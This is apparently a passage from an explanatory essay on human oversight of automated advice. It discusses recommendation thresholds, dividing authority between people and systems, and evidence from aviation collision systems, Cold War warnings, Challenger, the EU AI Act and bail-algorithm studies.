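With the penalty for rejecting a recommendation to act, the best cut-off for a system with two recommendations rises from 0.5 to about 0.56. The system then recommends acting less often, because people are afraid to reject that recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess's main result for designers is that a system should give a recommendation less often if people follow it too readily. In the example, raising the cut-off undoes only about a ninth of the harm caused by the penalty. Removing the penalty would undo all of it, so a hospital that can protect its surgeons from blame for reasonable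 overrides should do that first.

Adding "don't know" as a third message helps much more. Part of the gain comes simply from having three messages, which carry more information than two, and is unrelated to blame. The rest comes from cases in which the person can use his own evidence without defying a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess also show that withholding a probability close to the threshold can help if people treat the number as a recommendation. They prove that in some situations any recommendation is worse than none.

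The model assumes that people know the system's cut-off and draw the right conclusion from each message. If they do, the best cut-off for advice may be far from the best threshold for a decision. In the same game without penalties, suppose a missed event causes a loss of 9, a needless action causes a loss of 1, and the system's number is the probability of the event given the system's information. A system acting alone should then act when the number is above 0.1. The table shows the average loss per case when the system only advises.

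| Cut-off for "act" | Person combines the advice with his own evidence | Person simply obeys |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 1.25 |

The higher cut-off is better for a thoughtful user, who learns very little from a system that recommends acting in 90 per cent of cases, but it nearly triples the expected loss for a user who obeys. The heart-sound and mammogram experiments suggest that many users are closer to obeying, at least some of the time. It is therefore safer to keep the cut-off at the threshold for acting and also give the thoughtful user the probability. "Don't know" needs similar care, because an anxious patient might read it as permission to wait.

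### Highlighting facts instead

A system can also leave out both the recommendation and the probability, and instead highlight the few facts in a long file that matter most. Guo and Spiess (2026) study this design mathematically in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*. For a patient with stomach pain, the system might highlight two entries among 40 others, one noting that the pain has moved and one showing a high white blood cell count. The surgeon can check both against the record and combine them with what he knows. If a language model chooses the entries, the software can copy them directly from the file so that the model cannot invent them.

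The choice of facts can still mislead, depending on how the reader interprets it. Guo and Spiess distinguish a sophisticated reader, who also considers why the system chose these facts, from a naive one, who takes them at face value. If the system highlights only abnormal results and omits the patient's temperature, a sophisticated surgeon infers that the temperature was normal, while a naive one assumes it was typical for patients with the highlighted findings, which may mean a fever.

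A system designed for sophisticated readers can use its choice of facts as a code. For example, it might highlight the patient's age when an operation is advisable and his height when it is not. A naive reader would learn almost nothing from either. Guo and Spiess prove that the best policy for sophisticated readers can be arbitrarily bad for naive ones, and that finding it can take too much computation to be practical. They recommend designing for naive readers, for whom a simple method that adds one informative fact at a time often works well.

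They tested this method on survey data for about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul, using a simulated reader that estimated each home's price from the highlighted facts. Choosing up to ten facts separately for each home cut the reader's error by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home. The error was also lower than when the reader saw all 43 facts other than the price, because some true facts make a naive reader's estimate less accurate. For instance, a large floor area suggests a high price, which is misleading if the house is cheap for a reason not in the file.

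This advantage would probably be smaller in a hospital. In the basic model, the system has every fact about the case, including the quantity the reader is trying to estimate, so it can pick the facts that lead to the right answer. A program that advises a surgeon has to predict whether the appendix is inflamed. It would choose facts that support its prediction, and if the prediction was wrong, the surgeon would see true findings that all supported the wrong conclusion. The housing exercise had no human readers, so it didn't test whether people would question such a selection more readily than they question the word "operate".

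## Deciding who has the last word

Someone has to decide in advance what happens if the person using a system disagrees with its advice or doesn't respond in time. Final authority is the right to decide in those cases. A surgeon has it by default, because an operation doesn't begin until the surgeon starts it. A fighter pilot who has fainted in a dive can't use it, so the US Air Force lets the aircraft pull up automatically.

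### Five ways to divide authority

| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Time it needs | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Nothing happens | Enough to read the advice, decide and carry out the action | Acting on a false alarm |
| Action after consent | Nothing happens | Enough to decide and confirm | Acting on a false alarm |
| Action unless vetoed | The system acts | A countdown long enough to check the case | A missed event, and also a false alarm if someone is watching |
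| Automatic action that a person can interrupt | The system acts | None before the action starts | A missed event |
| Right to stop an action but not to start one | The action goes ahead if others have started it | Enough to stop the action before it does harm | Acting on a false alarm |

Advising an operator to act and seeking consent for a prepared plan differ mainly in how much time the operator needs. Suppose a satellite manoeuvre takes three hours to plan and ten minutes to approve. An operator who is told only to move the satellite needs more than three hours before the deadline. If the system has already planned the manoeuvre, ten minutes is enough.

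A right to interrupt is useful only if the person can undo what the system has started. This is possible after a needless climb, because the pilot can descend again, but not after a surgeon has removed a healthy appendix.

One-sided rights, which let a person stop an action but not order it alone, are common where a needless action would be catastrophic. An account in the National Security Archive, a collection of declassified documents in Washington, describes a Soviet submarine that American ships forced to dive during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Its captain believed that war had begun. Three officers had to agree before the submarine could fire a nuclear torpedo, and one refused.

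Giving more people the right to stop a launch blocks more mistaken launches, but also more justified ones. Suppose each officer blocks 60 per cent of mistaken launches and 5 per cent of justified ones. If they judge independently, three officers let through 6 per cent of the mistaken launches and 86 per cent of the justified ones. In practice, officers in the same submarine have the same information and the same fears, so the third adds less protection than if they judged independently.

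### When nobody answers

The choice between consent and veto matters only when the person doesn't respond. Suppose a system recommends acting 1,000 times and is right 200 times. The person responds in time to 70 per cent of the recommendations. When she does, she approves 95 per cent of the correct ones and rejects 60 per cent of the false alarms. Each needless action counts as one unit of loss.

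| Result of 1,000 recommendations | Consent required | Action unless vetoed | Automatic, no interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed events | 67 | 7 | 0 |
| Needless actions | 224 | 464 | 800 |
| Total harm if a missed event costs 9 units | 827 | 527 | 800 |
| Total harm if a missed event costs 3 units | 425 | 485 | 800 |

The first two arrangements differ only in the 300 cases without a response, of which 60 are real events and 240 are false alarms. If a missed event causes nine units of harm and acting on a false alarm causes one, acting in all 300 cases prevents 540 units of harm and causes 240. If a missed event causes only three units, acting prevents 180 and still causes 240.

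The system should generally act without a response if the share of unanswered recommendations that are correct is higher than the risk threshold. A system with accurate probabilities and a well-chosen threshold meets this condition by design, so the reason to require consent is doubt about the probabilities or the threshold. That doubt should carry more weight when the action is irreversible.

The calculation assumes that people pay equal attention under both arrangements. A clerk who knows the software will act anyway may check fewer cases, and one who has to confirm every action may start confirming without reading the cases.

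### How often pilots follow collision warnings

TCAS, the older of the two aircraft collision avoidance systems described earlier, gives instructions that the pilot has to carry out, such as "climb" or "level off". These are called resolution advisories. Under the standard model, pilots have five seconds to respond, which leaves very little time to think.

The best recent measurement of pilot compliance comes from two researchers at EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used 12 months of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace. The recordings covered more than nine million flight hours and included 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, long enough to judge the pilot's response.

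The pilots' responses were judged in two ways. The strict method compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the required speed. The more lenient one allows for the pilot's reaction time and the aircraft's limited acceleration. The allowance matters because even an ideal pilot in level flight needs about five seconds to react and another 3.1 to reach a normal rate of descent, or 8.1 seconds in total.

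| Response | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed, strict method | 37.9% | 55.1% |
| Followed, lenient method | 55.0% | 53.7% |
| Right direction but too weak, lenient method | 31.4% | 28.4% |
| None, opposite or excessive, lenient method | 13.6% | 17.9% |

Pilots followed barely half of the advisories properly, but in most other cases they at least moved in the right direction. A weak response is closer to partial acceptance than to an override. For advisories to climb or descend, full compliance did not exceed 33 per cent under either method, and about 5 per cent of responses under the lenient method went in the opposite direction.

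Michalski and Drozdowski found that correct responses increased the vertical distance between the aircraft, but poor responses that greatly reduced it were too rare for firm conclusions. They did not study the pilots' reasons, so their figures do not distinguish deliberate refusals from slow or confused responses.

Fortune (2015) reports a lower failure rate from an earlier EUROCONTROL study, in which roughly 25 per cent of pilots failed to take the correct action, and 36 per cent after follow-up alarms. The result depends so much on the method and the moment of measurement that the difference from the 2022 figures doesn't show that pilots got worse.

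Pilots can also lose the advice without rejecting it. In a two-week sample of 122,068 airline flights, 696 spent at least five minutes in a mode that warns of nearby traffic but never tells the pilot what to do. Michalski and Drozdowski think most of these crews had selected the mode by mistake. Another 1,715 flights had no working system.

Manufacturers have responded by automating more of the manoeuvre. Airbus offers a function that helps crews fly the advised manoeuvre. According to 50SkyShades, an aviation news site, the A380 and A350 can enter the right climb or descent without any pilot action, a capability Airbus added partly because it feared that pilots would react too slowly or wrongly. The system now carries out its advice automatically, though the pilot can still disconnect the autopilot.

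### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 passenger jet collided near Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people on both aircraft. Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, published the official account in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

Both aircraft were flying at about 36,000 feet on crossing paths. One controller in Zurich was handling them, along with a delayed Airbus on another frequency, while his colleague rested. Maintenance work on the radar system had disabled the visual conflict warning on his screen. The main telephone lines were also down, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not reach him.

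| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 33 | A Tupolev copilot points out the advice to climb, and the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to descend |
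| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing reports its descent to Zurich |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. The controller did not know about the advisories, because TCAS did not send them to the ground automatically. He also missed the Boeing's report, which partly overlapped with a call from the Airbus.

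Either authority could have separated the aircraft if both crews had obeyed it. The controller had asked only the Tupolev to change height.

| | Tupolev climbs, as TCAS advised | Tupolev descends, as the controller instructed |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing descends, as TCAS advised | They move apart | They descend together |
| Boeing stays level, as the controller expected | They move apart | They move apart |

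TCAS gives two equipped aircraft complementary manoeuvres, so if one pilot overrides its advice, the other pilot's advice can become dangerous to follow. Most medical advice is different, because a surgeon who rejects a program's recommendation doesn't change what is best for the next patient.

The Tupolev's crew had reasons to follow the controller rather than TCAS. He told them to descend before TCAS advised them to climb, explained that there was conflicting traffic and then repeated the instruction. The BFU believes that the crew would have followed TCAS if he had not spoken first. Their operations manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory, but it also described air traffic control as having the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The copilot who mentioned the advice to climb had no official role on the flight, and the captain did not take up his objection.

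The investigators named the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev's descent against the advisory as the two immediate causes. They also blamed contradictory rules and a company that had for years tolerated having only one controller on duty at night.

### How the rules changed

Before the accident, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, had told instructors that pilots should follow TCAS if a controller's instruction conflicted with it. Under its rules, controllers should not try to change an aircraft's path once the pilot reported a manoeuvre in response to an advisory. But the wider set of rules and manuals was inconsistent, and the Zurich controller never received a report he could act on.

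In October 2002 the BFU recommended requiring pilots to obey TCAS whatever the controller said. ICAO adopted a related amendment in March 2003, requiring airlines to include policies and training for these systems in their manuals from 27 November that year. Under the revised procedures, pilots are to follow the advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

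ICAO allows pilots to refuse an advisory that would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall or nearby ground take precedence. A pilot may therefore decline an advisory to climb, but may not descend instead. ICAO also warns that an aircraft the pilot can see may not be the one that triggered the advisory, which limits how far pilots should trust what they see.

Swiss guidance still follows this principle. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss civil aviation office (FOCA), describes an obligation for pilots to obey at once, even against instructions from air traffic control. However, the radar study found poor compliance long after the rule came into force, so an organisation that wants people to follow urgent advice also has to train them and measure what they do.

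### An aircraft that takes control and gives it back

When an aircraft is about to hit the ground, the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) flies the recovery itself and then returns control to the pilot. It entered service on F-16 fighters in 2014. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground.

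Pilots in this situation may be unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on a target, so asking for their consent could be useless. They can override the system, according to Defence Blog, but it works without any action from them.

If an automatic system needs the pilot's consent to pull up, it has to interrupt earlier. For example, an aircraft in a 30-degree dive at 250 metres per second loses 125 metres of height every second. With a net acceleration of four times gravity, it loses about another 214 metres while it pulls level. A system that acts without consent can therefore wait until the aircraft is a little over 214 metres above the ground. If the pilot needs two seconds to consent, the system has to ask at about 464 metres, so it would interrupt every pilot who meant to pull up safely between those two heights.

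Auto GCAS avoids most such interruptions by waiting. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter fleet, lists a design rule that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in its first recorded save, the system pulled an F-16 out of a steep attack on a ground target at the last possible second. This delay protects the pilot's authority, because a pilot in control would normally have pulled up before the system acts. It also gives pilots less reason to switch the system off.

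Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The counts are undated and may come from different times. Both organisations helped develop the system, which could bias their counts, but a last-second recovery from a dive is fairly strong evidence that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. Because the counts leave out needless activations, they show only the benefits of automatic control.

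The arrangement suits this task unusually well because the height of the ground is known, the recovery lasts a few seconds, and a needless recovery usually does little more than spoil a manoeuvre. The same authority would be far more dangerous in a system whose mistakes could not be undone.

### Stanislav Petrov and the false missile warning

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer was Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. The website Russia Matters, drawing on several Cold War histories, describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time improving the system's programs. He had about ten minutes to decide, and he reported that the alarm was false. Investigators later concluded that sunlight on high clouds had triggered the warnings.

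The political situation made a mistaken warning especially dangerous. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that leading Soviet officials feared a surprise attack. In 1981, Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, made it the agency's main objective not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike, an objective that leads to a low threshold for alarm. By 1983 he led the country.

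Petrov later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that ground radar showed nothing and that he did not trust the new system, though he admitted he was never certain. The small number of missiles alone could justify a large change in the probability. Suppose a real attack comes on one night in 100,000 and the system raises a false alarm on one night in 1,000. After an alarm, the odds are about 100 to 1 that it is false. If only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, and nearly all false alarms look like this one, the odds rise to 10,000 to 1. These figures are invented, but they show how a person can use evidence that the system does not use.

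He also had less authority than popular accounts suggest. He could pass on the warning or call it false, but he could not launch missiles. His superiors might have waited for radar to confirm the attack, so nobody knows whether a different report would have led to war. In a similar case in 1979, American computers warned of 2,200 Soviet missiles. According to the National Security Archive account, the United States prepared its bombers before radar and satellite data showed the warning was false.

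Petrov's decision shows that the system could give a false alarm and that a person could recognise it, but a single case can't establish that human judgement is generally better than the system's, or even that Petrov could reliably tell real alarms from false ones. One success in one attempt is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 5 per cent.

An officer who dismissed every warning without looking would also have been right that night. He would still have a perfect record today, because no nuclear attack has ever followed a warning. If a careful officer dismisses 90 per cent of false alarms and a careless one dismisses all of them, a single correct dismissal is slightly stronger evidence that an officer is careless than that he is careful. An organisation would have to test both officers with realistic simulated attacks to tell them apart.

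### The launch of Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would make the rubber rings sealing the joints between each booster's sections too stiff to hold in the hot gas. They recommended waiting until the temperature reached 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 °C), the lowest at which a shuttle's seals had been tested in flight.

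NASA managers objected to Thiokol's recommendation not to launch. Thiokol's managers then discussed the matter privately and withdrew the recommendation, although the engineers still opposed the launch. Challenger took off at about 36 degrees Fahrenheit (2 °C). A seal failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

When managers approved the Challenger launch against engineers' advice, they overrode a warning from people rather than a computer, but it was the same kind of override as a surgeon's decision to operate after advice to wait. They also used the evidence poorly. The discussion the night before the launch concentrated on flights with damaged seals, which had occurred in both warm and cold weather. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster also included the undamaged flights and found that damage was much more common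 in cold weather.

| Temperature of the seals at launch | Flights | Flights with damaged seals |
|---|---|---|
| 63 °F (17 °C) or lower | 4 | 4 |
| 66 °F (19 °C) or higher | 20 | 3 |

There had been only four cold flights, and none was nearly as cold as the planned launch. But a failed seal could kill the crew, which was far worse than a delay until a warmer day, so managers did not need proof of danger to justify waiting.

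Earlier shuttles had returned safely with damaged seals, and each return made the risk seem more acceptable. If Challenger had survived, the override would have looked sound too, even though the risk would have been the same.

Thiokol had a right in principle to stop the launch, but it belonged to the managers, and the engineers who had the evidence could not use it. The Tupolev's copilot was in the same position as the engineers. A right to stop offers little protection unless the people who understand the danger can use it, or can at least take their objection to someone outside the dispute.

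Petrov rejected a warning in 1983 and was right, while the managers at Thiokol and NASA rejected one in 1986 and were wrong. Always trusting the warning, or always trusting the person in charge, would therefore have failed in one of the two cases. In both, the safer choice kept the decision open, since the Soviet Union could still respond if radar confirmed an attack and NASA could have launched another day.

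### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many programs for scoring borrowers or assessing defendants. Companies that supply these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
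- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a button or a similar procedure

The Act also requires organisations that use such systems to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Advice, a veto or a right to interrupt could each satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act, depending on the risk, so a human need not consent to every action. But when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

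A general right to override would be a bad rule for TCAS because both crews need to follow the same authority. The Act largely leaves aircraft equipment to aviation law and does not cover military systems such as Auto GCAS.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU delayed them through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law was published on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), and its changes are in force (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Leaseurope (2026), a federation of leasing companies.

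A legal right to override a recommendation does not ensure that anyone can use it well. A bank employee who has to confirm 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If she also lacks the evidence behind them, she has little practical ability to decide, even though she formally has the final say.

### Who answers for the decision

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that such a person may end up taking the blame for a system they hardly controlled. She studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and how the media covered them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary of her argument by EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers working in industry, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

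This is a serious objection to adding a person to a system merely so that somebody has approved its decisions. The supplier can blame the employee for not overriding the system, and the employer can point out that she was allowed to, so neither has much reason to fix it. The employee may also protect herself by following advice she thinks is wrong, like the surgeon in the earlier example who fears an inquiry.

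The objection to removing all responsibility from the human decision-maker is that someone must be answerable. A person who goes to prison or loses a child because of a bad decision is owed an explanation and possibly compensation, and a computer program can't provide justice or money. If nobody answers for an override, a careless or prejudiced official can also reject good advice without consequences.

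Both arguments are persuasive, and they conflict only if one person has to answer for everything. It is fair to hold an employee responsible for how she used the time, evidence and authority she had. Her employer should answer for her workload and for choosing the threshold and the arrangement. The supplier should answer for faults in the system and misleading claims about its accuracy. If the employee had no realistic chance to disagree, signing the decision should not make her responsible for it.

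The Überlingen collision shows why it matters to separate safety investigations from decisions about blame. Blaming only the controller and the Tupolev's crew would have left the contradictory rules and the understaffed night shift in place. The BFU investigated the collision under a law that made preventing accidents its sole objective and excluded assigning blame. Courts and employers still have to decide who was at fault, but a separate inquiry makes it easier for people to admit why they followed or rejected the advice.

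## Measuring whether overrides improve decisions

Letting people override a system's advice improves decisions only if their overrides prevent more harm than they cause. To find out whether they do, a hospital or court has to compare the results of what its staff did with the results that following the advice would have produced. It can't tell from how often staff override the advice, or from a few memorable cases.

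### Counting what people do

A system's hit rate is the share of coming events for which it recommends acting. Its false-alarm rate is the share of all other cases for which it does so. When people can override, the effective hit rate is the share of coming events in which someone acted, and the effective false-alarm rate is the share of other cases in which someone acted needlessly. If people reject a share a of the true alarms and a share b of the false ones, and never act without an alarm, then

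effective hit rate = hit rate × (1 − a)

effective false-alarm rate = false-alarm rate × (1 − b)

Suppose the feared event is coming in 50 of 1,000 cases, and the system has a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent. It recommends acting in 45 of those 50 cases and in 190 of the other 950. At a threshold of 10 per cent, nine false alarms offset the benefit of one true alarm, so following all the advice has a net benefit of 0.045 − 0.190 / 9, or about 0.024 per case.

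| What people do with the 235 alarms | Events acted on | Needless actions | Net benefit per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow all of them | 45 | 190 | 0.024 |
| Ignore half at random | 22.5 | 95 | 0.012 |
| Reject half of the false alarms and 5% of the true ones | 42.75 | 95 | 0.032 |
| Reject half of the false alarms and 25% of the true ones | 33.75 | 95 | 0.023 |

In the last three rows, people override 41 to 50 per cent of alarms, but the net benefit in the best row is almost three times that in the worst.

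Rejecting alarms raises net benefit if the share of real events among the rejected alarms is below the risk threshold, which here is one in ten. Ignoring alarms at random fails this test, because 19 per cent of the rejected alarms are real. In the third row, only about 2 per cent of them are real. A person who can spot half of the false alarms can mistakenly reject up to 23 per cent of the true ones and still raise net benefit.

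The same rule applies in reverse when someone acts against advice to hold back. The system recommends holding back in 765 cases, five of which are real events. If a doctor acts in 30 of these cases and catches two of the five events, she finds 40 per cent of those the system missed, but she also acts needlessly 28 times, and net benefit falls by about 0.001. Her overrides would raise net benefit only if more than one in ten of the cases she picked were real.

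Overrides can also look skilful when the system is unsuited to its users. For people with a threshold of 25 per cent, following every alarm gives a net benefit of −0.018, and ignoring half of the alarms at random improves this to −0.009. A study that finds a benefit from overrides should therefore also report the benefit from the same number of random overrides.

### How overrides erode a risk limit

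Suppose a system's advice keeps the risk of death at 0.1 per cent per decision. People follow it 98 per cent of the time, and the other 2 per cent of decisions are overrides that carry a 5 per cent risk. The average risk is

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5% = 0.198%

The total risk about doubles, from an average of one death in 1,000 decisions to two. Twenty overrides among those 1,000 decisions account for half of the risk. The chance of getting through 100 decisions without a death falls from 90 to 82 per cent.

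Even if the advice guaranteed survival, the same overrides would leave an average risk of 0.1 per cent, so making the advice safer can't solve this problem. It takes at least 49 cautious overrides to cancel one risky one, because staying behind when the system says it is safe to go avoids a risk of at most 0.1 per cent, while each risky override adds 4.9 percentage points. An organisation that wants to keep the average risk below 0.12 per cent can allow about one risky override in 245 decisions.

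But the 5 per cent may be the system's own estimate, and the person may have overridden the advice because she knew the estimate was too high. If the real risk of these overrides is 0.5 per cent, the average risk rises only to about 0.11 per cent. The record of deaths would eventually show which figure is right, but after 60 overrides without a death, the real risk could still be about 5 per cent.

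### Outcomes that nobody sees

These calculations assume that someone eventually learns whether each event was coming, but nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have fled or committed a crime if released. If a judge detained 100 people whom a program recommended releasing, the court's records would be the same whether 40 of them would have done so or only five.

If a judge releases a defendant against the program's advice, the court finds out what the defendant does. If the judge instead detains someone the program would have released, the court can't observe what that person would have done. It therefore sees mistaken overrides only when they lead to release, and reviewing only the cases that went badly will push judges towards detaining more people.

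Estimating how detained defendants would have behaved from released defendants with the same risk score can mislead. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain why in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on courts and algorithms. Judges see things that the score leaves out, such as a gang tattoo or an expression of remorse. If they use this information to decide whom to detain, the people they detain differ from those they release, even at the same score. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

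The outcomes that courts do record are also imperfect measures. Police never learn of many crimes, and the number of arrests depends partly on how many officers patrol an area. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in studies that count missed court dates, which courts observe directly.

### Randomising who sees the advice

Researchers can get around the missing outcomes by randomly choosing the cases in which decision-makers see the advice. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that such a trial can measure the difference the advice makes even though half of the relevant outcomes stay hidden.

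In an invented example, a judge decides 1,000 cases without advice and 1,000 with it.

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 750 | 720 |
| Released and misbehaved | 150 | 130 |
| Released and behaved | 600 | 590 |

The advice prevented 20 mistaken releases. The number of needless detentions is unknown in both groups, but because people were assigned to the groups at random, about the same number in each would behave if released. If that number is G, the judge needlessly detained G − 600 people without advice and G − 590 with it. The advice therefore caused ten more needless detentions, whatever G is. In this example, the advice is worthwhile unless a needless detention is more than twice as bad as a mistaken release.

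The method requires that the advice affect defendants only through the judge's decision. This could fail if a defendant behaves differently because he learns that the system rated him dangerous. The method also requires that a judge's decision in one case not depend on whether she saw advice in earlier cases.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. The PSA uses age and criminal history to score a defendant's risk of missing a court date, committing a new crime, or committing a new violent crime. A separate formula turns the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the defendant on a promise to return. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests. The judge saw the recommendation in 948 of them, chosen at random.

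Seeing the tool's recommendation had little effect on the judge. The judge's decision differed from the tool's in 30 per cent of cases without the advice and 24 per cent with it. The advice made no statistically significant difference to the judge's error rate for any of the three outcomes, and it did not make the judge significantly better at recognising which advice to reject.

An earlier analysis of the same trial by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect. It found some signs that the tool made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it classed as risky, but no substantial change in racial differences.

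These results come from about 40 per cent of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method rather than as final findings. With fewer than 1,000 cases in each group, the trial could easily have missed an improvement of two percentage points. Cash bail also doesn't always lead to detention, since some defendants pay it and go home.

Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges may have expected less blame for a mistake if the algorithm had recommended the same decision. Judges may therefore override recommendations less often because they feel safer from blame, even if they have learned nothing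 new about the defendant.

### Bounding what cannot be measured

The tool never decided a case alone in Dane County, so randomising its advice doesn't show what would have happened if it had. Ben-Michael and colleagues instead calculated the best and worst results the tool could have had, given the outcomes they observed.

The 943 cases without advice show how this works. The judge and the tool disagreed in 284 of them.

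| Judge's decision | Tool's recommendation | Cases | Behaviour after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 | Seen |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 | Not seen |

Following the tool would have imposed needless bail on those of the 195 who behaved well. It would have spared at most 89 people needless bail, even if all of them would have behaved well without it. Following the tool would therefore have caused more needless bail than the overrides did, unless over 54 per cent of the 195 misbehaved. That is improbable, because in the trial as a whole about 25 per cent of defendants were arrested for a new crime and 18 per cent missed a court date.

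The full analysis, which also uses details of each case, reached the same conclusion. The tool alone would have imposed substantially more needless bail than the judge, and its total error rate for new violent crime was significantly higher.

Whether the judge or the tool decides better depends on how bad a needless bail is compared with the harm it is meant to prevent. For violent crime, the data favour the judge if a needless bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a release that ends in violence, which corresponds to a risk threshold of about 26 per cent. For missed court dates, they favour the judge only if the ratio is at least 1.63, a threshold of 62 per cent. Below these thresholds, the trial doesn't show which is better.

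Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the defendants' details to Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too was much harsher than the judge. This shows that researchers can use one trial to assess a system that was not part of it, although the result is only weak evidence about later models.

They then looked for the cases in which showing the PSA would help most. Their best rule was to show it only for defendants with fairly high scores for both missing court and new crime, plus a warning of violence. Compared with never showing the PSA, this rule would reduce the error rate for new crime by only one percentage point.

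### Comparing strict and lenient judges

Courts often assign cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges release more people than others. One judge may therefore release defendants whom another would have detained, which lets researchers observe some of the outcomes that would be missing if those defendants had been detained.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured bail judges' overrides of a program's recommendations in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The program scored each defendant and recommended detention for the riskiest 16 per cent. The study defined misconduct as missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime before the case ended.

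Invented figures can illustrate the method. A judge releases 80 per cent of defendants, and 17 per cent of those she releases misbehave. At the same release rate, the program would release the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores. She detained some of these people, so nobody knows how they would have behaved. But one colleague released 85 per cent of his defendants in this low-score group, and 14 per cent of those released misbehaved. Another released 95 per cent, and 15 per cent misbehaved. Extending this trend to a release rate of 100 per cent gives 15.5 per cent, the estimated misconduct rate if everyone in the group went free. The judge's overrides have therefore increased misconduct by an estimated 1.5 percentage points.

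The comparison needs to hold the release rate fixed because people in jail can't miss court, so a lenient judge would otherwise look bad merely for releasing more people. If she ranks defendants as the program does and only prefers to release more of them, her misconduct rate will match the program's at her release rate. Any difference comes from how well she picks out the risky defendants.

Judges in the two places rejected advice about equally often.

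| | Dane County, when the judge saw the advice | Mid-Atlantic city |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter advice rejected | 48% | 54% |
| Advice to release rejected | 11% | 12% |
| All advice rejected | 24% | 18% |

In the city, overrides made decisions worse on average, raising misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent of its usual level. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the program when they overrode it, while the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges would have done no worse by choosing their overrides at random.

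The better judges overrode the recommendations about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They were of similar age, background and political affiliation, and no more experienced, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The better judges differed from the others mostly in how they used information that the score ignored. All the judges received a report with details such as a full description of the charges, whether the defendant was homeless, and a pretrial officer's warning that he threatened a witness. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The others also detained people for having an address in another state, which is a weak predictor of misconduct.

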